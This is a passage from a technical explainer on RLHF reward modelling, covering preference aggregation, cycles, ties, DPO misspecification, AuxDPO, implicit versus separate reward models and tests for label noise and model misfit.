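In the 55–55–95 example, the Borda count is 1.10 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C. Xiao and colleagues credit the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues, who studied "hidden context" in RLHF, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's group. Here the hidden context is whether the annotator is one of the 45% who dislike A.

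The result assumes that each answer has its own free reward and that annotators compare all pairs equally often. The fit ranks A first if they compare B with C less than one seventh as often as they compare A with each rival, or if C is missing from the data. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developers sampled, even though each annotator sees only two answers at a time.

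Like the Borda count, a reward fitted to people with different tastes measures how often an answer wins against the rivals in the dataset, which can differ from how much people value the answer on average. In the earlier example, 10% of people found one answer offensive. That answer's average reward was 0.6 lower than the other's, but it won 56% of comparisons, so a reward fitted to those comparisons puts it ahead by 0.24.

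Ranking B first is a mistake if the developer wants the majority to decide, but reasonable if the developer wants an answer that few people dislike, since B's average rank is 1.6 and A's is 1.9. The developer has to choose between these aims because the population has no single true reward.

### Cycles

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person is consistent. Suppose one third of people rank the answers A, B, C, one third B, C, A, and one third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Maximum likelihood gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

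Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can match the majority's order exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The 55–55–95 example contains no cycle, so a reward with the right order exists, but maximum likelihood does not find it. Liu, Long and colleagues also show that if at least three labelers each rank the answers at random according to a probability model, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. If every ranking is equally likely, three labelers and three answers produce a cycle only 5.6% of the time. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three labelers, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about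 a tenth as likely.

These theorems describe random rankings, so they do not show how often real annotators' preferences form cycles. A cycle among thousands of answers may do little harm. If it connects three good answers that people find hard to rank, giving them equal rewards is sensible. A cycle does more harm if, at each step, two-thirds of people strongly prefer one answer to the next.

### Ties and the other answers on offer

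The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so developers who let annotators declare ties must decide how to count them. Suppose 30% of people choose the first answer, 10% choose the second and 60% see no difference. Dropping the ties gives the first answer a win rate of 75% and a reward gap of 1.1. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer gives it a win rate of 60% and a gap of 0.4, just over a third as large.

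Some developers show annotators more than two answers and ask for the best. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry makes each answer's chance of being chosen proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. Zhu and colleagues use this extension for their K-wise guarantee. The extension implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that adding an option never changes the relative chances of the others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is implausible for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs as pets and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half should still choose "dog". A model that gives all three equal rewards predicts that only a third will.

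Their main example is the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, to which GPT-3.5 gives a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. When annotators compare one answer from each model and most prefer GPT-4's, the learned reward correctly scores GPT-4 higher. But when each query contains one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the learned reward can score GPT-3.5 higher, even though most annotators still prefer GPT-4.

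The reversal happens because the three near-copies of the informative answer split the majority's vote. Suppose 70% of people want the informative answer and choose at random among its three near-copies. The short answer then gets 30% of the choices and each near-copy gets about 23%, so the fitted reward puts the short answer ahead by 0.25. If the same people compared the answers in pairs, the fitted reward would put the informative answer ahead by 0.85. With three near-copies, the reversal occurs whenever fewer than 75% of people prefer the informative answer.

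Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward to pairwise comparisons and then optimizes it. The risk is greater with other query formats, such as asking people to pick the best of four texts, as OpenAI did in its 2019 experiments. Xu and colleagues also report harmful results from ordinary pairwise data with two other training methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration.

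### How to test for misfit

Most preference datasets cannot reveal any of these failures. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, observe that each answer typically appears in only one comparison. They contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. When a prompt has only two answers and one label, some difference in reward always fits the label. Rankings such as those from InstructGPT's labelers cannot reveal cycles either, because ranking the answers forces each labeler to be consistent.

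A team can instead collect repeated labels on all three pairs in a set of three answers. The Bradley–Terry model then requires

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(B over A) · P(C over B) · P(A over C).

In the 90–90–75 example, the left side is 27 times the right, and in the 55–55–95 example it is 19 times the right. About 20 independent labels per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting misfits this large in a single set of answers. If the model's predictions were wrong by only 5 points, the team would need 200 or more labels per pair.

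A simple count of cycles is harder to interpret, because chance also produces cycles. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If the team collects one independent label for each pair, 13% of these sets of three labels will contain a cycle, compared with 25% under pure guessing. The equation above avoids this problem because chance cycles under Bradley–Terry are equally common in both directions.

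### Tests on AI judges and on people

AI judges do produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three AI judges to compare long answers to questions. The rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these cycles, because they ran every query three times at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and took the majority choice. They classify a set of answers as untestable when the first two choices already rule out a cycle. If their rates exclude these sets, a judge that guessed would have a rate of 50%.

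Some of the cycles may come from the order in which a judge sees the answers. The test's illustration lists the pairs as A with B, B with C, and C with A. In that layout, a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a cycle every time. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the answers in a separate test, accuracy changed by 0.5 points for GPT-4o but fell by 1.7 for Llama-4 and 2.0 for Gemini-2.5. The judges' cycle rates rank in the same order, but three judges are too few to establish the cause. A team can reduce the effect of answer order by asking about each pair in both orders and counting only choices that stay the same.

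Language models' own preferences also fail to fit a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on every pair within four sets of 50 items (jokes, people in car-accident dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives), using four wordings and both presentation orders. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

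Chawla and colleagues' test covers Bradley–Terry and any other model in which each option has a fixed score and every choice adds independent noise from the same distribution. Under these models, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of the other two. The 90–90–75 example breaks this rule by 15 points. They measured the average violation and compared it with simulated data from a single ordering plus noise. They rejected the single ordering for every model and task, even with the wording and presentation order held fixed. The typical excess over the simulated data ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the accident dilemmas. The simulation approximates the unknown scores with Borda counts, and the test does not rule out noise that is correlated between options.

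A mixture of several consistent orderings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering. This does not necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values, since violations also occurred on questions of fact. Two of the orderings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third, while the main one ranked it 41st. The experiments tested preferences between people, jokes and facts, whereas a judge in a training pipeline compares answers to a prompt. The results are still a reason to test any model that supplies labels, because OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest violations.

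These studies provide little direct evidence about people. Jahan and colleagues report no cycle rate in their main text for their 1.3 million human comparisons. Most of those comparisons come from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange, which cannot form a cycle because each answer has a single total. Chawla and colleagues did analyse human votes on the accident dilemmas, and their mixture model needed the equivalent of 2.57 orderings. The ordering with the most weight (59%) favours protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favours protecting doctors and executives. But their table of test results under fixed wording and order covers only the language models. The human result indicates that a single ordering is too simple for these votes, but it doesn't show how often majorities form cycles.

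Papers on cyclic preferences often cite Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, in which some people made intransitive choices between gambles and between college applicants. These experiments show that people can be intransitive when options differ in several respects, but a developer can't infer from them how often this happens with chatbot answers and has to measure it on the actual annotation task.

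### Whether the right order is enough

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why RLHF works despite these problems. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of answers, because paying for two labels per pair would double the cost. Every observed win rate is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is its number of wins. If an answer wins all its comparisons, no other answer can have as many wins, so it gets the highest reward. The fitted reward also ranks all the answers in majority order whenever the labels contain such an order.

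"Majority" here means the majority of labels in the dataset, which may differ from the population's majority. Suppose different people label the three pairs in the 55–55–95 example. A wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, B wins both 43% of the time, and C wins both 2% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle. The theorem holds in every case, yet B comes first more often than A. If one randomly chosen person labels all three pairs, the reward matches that person's ranking, so A comes first 55% of the time.

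The theorem also gives each answer its own reward, whereas a neural reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a blunt answer, a balanced one and a slightly worse balanced one, and people's preferences among them follow the 55–55–95 pattern. Each pair has one label, but the reward model is effectively trained on 10,000 labels for each kind of pair. It learns the average win rates and ranks the balanced answer first, as before. Using one label per pair therefore does less to preserve the majority order than the theorem suggests.

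In the 90–90–75 example, one label per pair puts A first 68% of the time and produces a cycle 21% of the time, even though the population's majority preferences contain no cycle. A single label also doesn't show how strong a preference is. When one answer wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising however large that answer's reward becomes. In practice, the model's finite size and limited training determine the gap between that reward and the others.

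If a team has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with a single majority label before fitting. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat and puts A first in the 55–55–95 example. This method requires reliable majorities, but with five labels on a pair that splits 55 to 45, the majority label is right only 59% of the time. The method also treats a 55% win and a 95% win as equal, so it discards the preference strengths that a KL-penalized policy uses. Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's consistency with majorities in practice largely incidental, since it results from a limited labelling budget.

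Sun and colleagues offer a different defense of the standard approach, arguing that a reward model does not need accurate choice probabilities if it ranks answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leads to the same best answer. They assume that a true utility exists and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the utility gap is larger. If the curve relating accuracy to the gap is also the same for all pairs, a better answer has a higher win rate against every rival. It therefore has a higher Borda count, and a Bradley–Terry fit with the same number of comparisons for each pair gets the order right even if the true curve is not logistic. This is a good reason not to worry much about the curve's exact shape.

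Neither numeric example satisfies the assumption. In the 90–90–75 example, A and C should have the largest utility gap, so people should choose A over C at least 90% of the time, but they do so only 75% of the time. The fitted order is still correct. In the 55–55–95 example, the assumption fails by 40 points and the fitted order is wrong. The argument therefore applies to errors in the shape of the curve, but not to choices that come from several conflicting standards.

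Their formal guarantee also requires much higher agreement than human labels usually provide. It gives a lower bound on how often the learned order is right, based on how often the model agrees with the annotators. Even with the most favourable values of its other quantities, the bound is above zero only when agreement exceeds about 94%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the AI judges in Jahan and colleagues' study matched human choices less than 70% of the time.

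Ranking answers correctly is not always enough for policy training either. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the KL penalty leaves a choice between two policies. One always gives the middle answer, for an average reward of 1. The other gives the worst and best answers half the time each, for an average of 5, so it is better. If a reward model learns 0, 9 and 10 instead, the ranking is the same, but the first policy now scores 9 and the second still scores 5. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings where this problem does not arise, such as choosing the best of several samples.

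### Models that can represent cycles

A general preference model (GPM) replaces the single score with a list of numbers for each answer. It compares two answers by combining their lists in a formula that changes sign when the answers swap places. With two numbers per answer, the answers can be pictured as points on a circle, each preferred to the next one round, as in rock-paper-scissors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that such a model can fail to represent a complicated cycle together with an answer that beats everything in it. Their hybrid model adds the difference between the two answers' ordinary reward scores to the cyclic part.

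They trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers. GPM and the hybrid each came in two sizes, and the table gives the better result for each.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best GPM | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

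GPM alone was half a point better than Bradley–Terry on the smaller model and no better on the larger one. The hybrid gained 1.7 points on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger. These gains are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. For example, removing one of the hybrid's constraints raised the larger version on Llama from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best result for the full design. On the benchmark's ties questions, which include several correct answers, the hybrid on Llama scored 74.51% and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%.

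The benchmark also does not show whether the gains come from representing cycles, since sorting answers into correct and incorrect ones cannot create a cycle. Huang and colleagues tested cycles directly only on artificial preferences they built from rated answers. On these preferences, the hybrid was quicker than GPM to identify an answer that beat all the others, and it reached higher final accuracy. The smallest GPM failed to learn the cycles.

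Training with such a model requires a different objective, because cyclic preferences do not give each answer a score to maximize. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two policies. Each is trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing alone. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives A in the 55–55–95 example and gives each answer a third of the time in the cycle with two-to-one majorities. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, so a minority's favourite can still disappear from the policy's output when 55% of people share a different favourite.

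Huang and colleagues compared preference models within self-play training, a practical form of this game. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with preference models based on Gemma-2B, the win rate was 40.9% with Bradley–Terry, 42.1% with GPM and 46.8% with the hybrid. The hybrid's result also reflects a new training schedule that gives more weight to the ordinary reward at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. When they trained the larger Gemma-2-9B, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 38.4% to 48.8% with Bradley–Terry and to 52.2% with the hybrid and the new schedule. Bradley–Terry, which does not model cycles, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement.

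GPT models judged all of these contests, and such judges can have cyclic preferences themselves. Huang and colleagues say their checks against human judgments support the results. Every run they compare, including the Bradley–Terry runs, uses self-play, so the win rates do not show whether Nash-style training outperforms ordinary RLHF with PPO.

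## Checking whether the model can represent the true reward

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one true reward. It also requires realizability, which means that some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces that reward. If no setting does, some error can remain no matter how many comparisons a team collects, as Latham and Moharrami point out.

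The rewards a model can express depend on the training method. A separate reward model reads the finished answer and can learn any score that its network can compute. DPO has no separate reward model, so it can learn only rewards of the form β · log(π/π₀), where π is a policy that the language model can represent. This form would not restrict DPO if the language model could represent every probability distribution over answers, because it could then represent the optimal policy for every reward.

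Theorists usually assume that the model can represent the true reward, or something close to that. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the policy class contains the KL-optimal policy for every bounded reward. They call this realizability assumption standard and note that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs it. A larger class makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the guarantee, because the bound they quote for DPO grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class.

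### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO learns when the true reward lies outside its class. They assume unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and perfect optimization. For each pair of answers, the average DPO loss then has two parts. One is the entropy of people's choices, which no model can reduce. The other is the KL divergence between the true choice rate and the rate the model predicts. DPO therefore finds the reward r in its class that minimizes

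sum over pairs of n(pair) · KL(true choice rate ‖ choice rate predicted by r),

where n(pair) is the number of times people compared that pair. Geometrically, this projects the true reward onto the class. If the class contains the true reward, the minimum is zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors the model makes.

The paper's example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third and the expected reward is 1. DPO's implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. Up to that constant, DPO can therefore express only multiples of [1, −1, 0], and no multiple has the same gaps between rewards as [1, 2, 0].

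The first answer is better than the third, and matching that preference requires a positive w. The second answer is better than both others, which requires a negative w. The slope of the loss at w = 0 shows which side wins. DPO moves towards a positive w, and so ranks the first answer above the better second one, whenever

n₁₃ > 2 · n₁₂ + 1.65 · n₂₃.

Gopalan and colleagues tested two sets of counts in simulation. Their results match β = 1. The last row of the table adds the exact RLHF solution for that β, computed from the true reward within the same one-parameter policy class.

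| Method | Counts (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Probability of answers 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | 19%, 51%, 30% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | any | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best answer less likely than it was before training, makes a worse one more likely, and lowers the expected reward. It fails because it also uses the narrow policy class as its reward class. Poor coverage is not the cause, since the starting policy gives every answer the same probability. The narrow policy class alone is not enough to cause the failure, because RLHF improves the policy within that class. A separate reward model with three free scores learns [1, 2, 0] from either set of counts. Optimizing that reward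 cannot lower the expected reward, because the starting policy is always available with no KL penalty.

### Whether the example applies to a large language model

Gopalan and colleagues derive their general results from a linear approximation. Near the starting policy, the implicit reward of an answer changes in proportion to the gradient of its log-probability, so the possible rewards form a flat surface. The approximation is accurate when β is large, because the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to its starting point. The error shrinks roughly as 1/β, but so does the distance the policy moves. At β = 10, DPO with the unbalanced counts lowers the expected reward in the example only to 0.99.

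The reversal does not require a large β, because the set of implicit rewards in this example is exactly flat apart from the constant, so the inequality for the counts holds at every β. At β = 0.1, DPO would give the first answer 98% of the time, for an expected reward of about 0.98, while RLHF with the true reward would nearly always give the second, for an expected reward of about 2. A transformer's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, so the large-β results guarantee nothing for it at β = 0.1.

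The number of parameters matters more for the comparison with real models. Gopalan and colleagues argue that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so the true reward will typically lie outside the class of rewards it can represent. But the projection depends only on the pairs that people compared. One of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8.03 billion trainable parameters, and they report that UltraFeedback, the source of their training data, has about 340,000 comparisons, which contain at most 680,000 answers. If the gradients for those answers are linearly independent, the linearized model can fit any combination of rewards for them. Comparing one pair frequently would then not force an error on another pair, whereas it does with three answers and one parameter.

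Errors can still occur on answers outside the dataset, depending on how the model generalizes. The conflict in the example is more likely when developers train only a few parameters, such as a small adapter, or stop training early, because answers with similar features must then receive similar rewards. The example proves that DPO can fail without noise or bad luck, but it does not show how often large models fail this way.

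### AuxDPO

The correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose relies on a property of RLHF near the starting policy. Two different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy if their difference δ satisfies

average of δ(x, y) · (gradient of log π₀(y given x)) = 0,

where the average runs over prompts and the starting policy's answers. AuxDPO adds such an offset δ to the implicit reward of each answer and learns the offsets together with the policy. In the example, an offset qualifies if it is the same for the first two answers. The true reward can then be written as

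[1, 2, 0] = [−0.5, 0.5, 0] + [1.5, 1.5, 0].

The policy learns the first part and the offset absorbs the second, regardless of how many times each pair is compared. AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, while the exact RLHF solution at β = 1 is about −1.0. The sign is right, but the magnitude is only about half what it should be because the property holds exactly only in the limit of large β.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It outperformed DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training setting. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also had a large advantage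 when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, as one would expect if it corrects for a model class that is too small.

These gains are substantial, but their cause is less certain. When the gradients are independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, so AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch and add a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. These offsets could also help by fitting unusual labels so that the policy does not have to. The language-model experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO and two of its variants, IPO and DPOP, but not with two-stage RLHF, so they do not show that AuxDPO comes closer to the RLHF solution.

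### RLHF and DPO when a class is too small

RLHF does better in the example because its reward model is accurate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also considers reward models that cannot represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues measure each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and first assume unlimited data and exact optimization.

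If the policy class and the reward class are both large enough, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimal policy. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Training DPO on fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers does not always close this gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to make DPO follow the RLHF objective. If only the reward class is too small, DPO finds the optimal policy, while RLHF may optimize a wrong reward. If both classes are too small but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and standard DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform them. In the remaining cases, either RLHF or DPO can perform better.

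A team therefore needs to know whether its reward model class or its policy class is more limited. Reward models are often smaller than policies. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with up to 175 billion. But the policy has a harder function to represent. Suppose people reward a solution for ending with the right number. A reward model is given the finished solution and only has to check the number. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probabilities for the first token must reflect how likely the reference policy is to reach the right number after each possible first token. The optimal policy thus depends on both the reward and the reference policy's behaviour over all continuations, and a network that can represent the reward may be too small to represent the optimal policy.

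*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika and colleagues, 2024) also observed that the optimal policy can be more complicated than the reward. Shi and colleagues summarize its error rates for n comparisons as d_P/n for DPO and √(d_R/n) for RLHF, where d_P and d_R are the numbers of parameters in the policy and the reward. Ignoring constants, RLHF has the lower error until n reaches d_P²/d_R, after which DPO does.

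Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can also need less data than DPO when both classes contain the truth. In their example, each answer consists of two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. With n samples, an RLHF estimator limited to k features has an error of order k · log d / n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d², because mixing in the reference policy makes all d features relevant. RLHF's advantage shrinks as k grows. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. With 4,096 features, RLHF's error would then be smaller by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9, ignoring constants. The estimator also requires an impractical search for the best k features. The error bound for their computationally efficient alternative, √(k · log d / n), is no smaller than d/n at the sample sizes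 where DPO's limit applies.

The experiment compared RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness reward model as the gold reward model. The weak policy had the first half of its layers frozen, and the weak reward model had only its last block and output layer trained. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. However, in the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF used the gold reward itself, so the reward had no estimation error. The weak reward model was trained on a dataset's safety labels. If those labels did not come from the gold model, part of its error comes from disagreement between the labels and the gold model, not from limited capacity.

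### Implicit and separate reward models

Even when a reward class contains a suitable reward, training may select a different one that fits the comparisons equally well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training the same language models in two ways, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. One version computes its score with a new output layer, and the other uses β · log(π/π₀), as DPO does.

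Razin and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. The separate reward model and the implicit one both learned to rank these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases of the answers, the separate model still scored 100%, while the implicit one scored about 2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

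The cause is how each version updates its scores. When a separate reward model learns that "I agree" is good, it also raises the score of answers with similar internal activations, such as "That's right". An implicit reward model instead raises the probability of particular words. Since the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, other words that fit there can become less likely, even if they mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues derive this for a model with fixed features, but they trained all the weights in their experiments.

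They also compared the two versions on larger datasets, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in choosing the better answer.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
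| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward model does much worse than the explicit one when the wording changes, but better when models trained on chat judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the question of why it does better there to future work. Teams that want to score answers with a DPO-trained model should therefore test it on the kind of change they expect.

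Some researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, but it did not produce a single correct route. Their theory shows that a policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin m without making correct answers more than e^(m/β) times as likely as before, so a policy with an accurate implicit reward can still be extremely unlikely to produce a correct answer.

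### Distinguishing misspecification from label noise

Held-out accuracy below 100% does not show that a separate reward model is misspecified. If every pair has a reward gap of 1, even the true reward predicts only 73% of labels, because the labels are noisy. A model that misranks 27% of pairs because it cannot represent some aspect of quality would also score 73% on noiseless labels.

Disagreement among labelers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This would happen if each labeler picked the better answer 84% of the time on every pair, and no model could then predict individual labels with more than 84% accuracy. But the same agreement rate could come from labelers who are unanimous on some pairs and guess on the rest, which would lower the limit to 73%. A reward model with 72% accuracy could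 therefore be about 1 point or about 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

The results of Razin and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way. Their separate reward models reached 97% accuracy on mathematics but only 75% on chat. Noisier chat labels could explain the difference, since mathematical answers are right or wrong and their labels should contain little noise. The models may equally be better at representing correctness than the qualities that make a chat answer good. Disagreement between people is unlikely to explain the difference, because UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI evaluator, as Viano and colleagues note.

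Collecting many labels on each test pair reduces the noise. If people choose the better answer 75% of the time on every pair, the true reward agrees with a single label 75% of the time and with the majority of nine independent labels 95% of the time. For a model that misranks a quarter of pairs, agreement would rise much less. Its errors could still come from too little training data, so the team also needs to check whether the errors shrink as it adds training comparisons.

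A team can remove the uncertainty about noise by experimenting with a gold reward model. It treats the gold model's scores as the true reward, draws artificial labels from them with the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains a smaller reward model on those labels. Because the team knows every choice rate, it can calculate the lowest average loss any model could achieve, which is 0.58 nats per label if all reward gaps are 1. If the smaller model's held-out loss levels off at 0.62 as the number of labels grows, noise cannot explain the extra 0.04. The team should then rule out poor optimization by training longer or with other settings. Reaching the minimum is less informative, because the scores of a gold model with a similar architecture may be easier to represent than people's judgments.

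With human labels, a team can train models of different sizes on the same comparisons. If the small model no longer improves with more data and a larger model reaches a lower held-out loss, the small model's class was too limited. If both are still improving with more data, the larger one may just be learning more from each comparison. If both level off at the same loss, the cause may be noise or a limitation they share. Gopalan and colleagues ran a related experiment with DPO, varying the share of trainable layers. Accuracy generally rose with the share, with smaller gains above 75%. This is consistent with limited capacity, but they kept the data fixed, so the models with more trainable layers could also have been learning more from each comparison.

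Misspecification can also produce a pattern in the errors. If a reward model is correct, its predicted win rates should match people's choices within any group of held-out pairs, however noisy the individual labels are. Suppose a team selects 2,000 held-out pairs in which one answer is at least twice as long as the other. The model predicts that the longer answer will win 70% of the time, but people choose it only 58% of the time. Random variation would account for only about two points, so the 12-point difference is a real error. If the error persists as the training data grow, the model probably cannot represent how length affects people's choices.

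A single average over all long answers can miss such an error. When maximum likelihood fits a linear output layer without a penalty on its weights, the prediction errors on the training pairs have zero correlation with every feature the layer uses. A model with a length feature will therefore get the overall effect of length right, even if it fails to capture that people like long answers to requests for instructions and dislike them for simple factual questions. The team should check length separately for each kind of prompt. It can then add the suspected combination, such as length on factual questions, as an extra input to the output layer and retrain the model. A clear fall in held-out loss would show that the original model had not captured this effect.

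## Checking whether the features stay fixed during training

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues requires a feature map φ chosen before anyone sees the labels. The map can be complicated, as in Latham and Moharrami's example of a frozen neural encoder, where only a new last layer is trained on the comparisons. Developers usually train the layers beneath as well, either by updating every weight or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. In both cases, training on the labels changes the last layer's inputs, so φ does not stay fixed.

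### What the labels change in the bound

The proof relies on label errors cancelling out, but they may not if the features depend on the labels. Suppose 1,000 labels are coin flips. A yes-or-no feature chosen in advance will usually match between 47% and 53% of them. The best of a million unrelated features will match about 58% by luck, but only about 50% of new labels. Training the features similarly searches for ones that fit the labels, and a bound for fixed features does not account for that search.

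The dimension d also becomes unclear. With 4,096 fixed features and the 340,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, the square root of d/n is 0.11. If d has to count all 8.03 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the square root is about 154, and the bound is uninformative. Adapters help less than their size suggests, since a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix already has 131,072 weights. Many of these weights may hardly affect the reward, but the theorem does not discount them.

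The matrix Σ, which records how the compared answers differ, can become misleading when the features change during training. Suppose few comparisons involve false citations. With the original features, the coverage term would be large for a policy whose answers differ in whether their citations are true. Training can bring the activations for true and false citations closer together, because separating them does little to help predict the labels. The coverage term computed from the new activations then falls, even though the data cover false citations no better than before.

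Assuming fixed features also causes a problem for pessimism, because its confidence set varies only the last-layer weights. Retraining from another random start may produce different features that fit the labels equally well but score new answers differently, and the set leaves out the resulting reward functions.

A team can restore the assumption by training the features on half the comparisons, freezing them, and fitting a new last layer to the other half. For the second half, φ is then fixed in advance, and n is the number of comparisons in that half. The two halves should not share prompts or annotators, and the true reward must still be linear in the learned features. Latham and Moharrami note that their policy results can also cover other reward models, given an error bound that holds for all answers at once. Their likelihood argument does not automatically provide such a bound for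 a jointly trained network.

### When fine-tuning is nearly linear

The assumption can be nearly true even if every weight moves, provided the weights move very little. Write f(x, y; θ) for the reward that a network with weights θ gives an answer, and θ₀ for the weights before training. For small changes,

f(x, y; θ) ≈ f(x, y; θ₀) + ∇f(x, y; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

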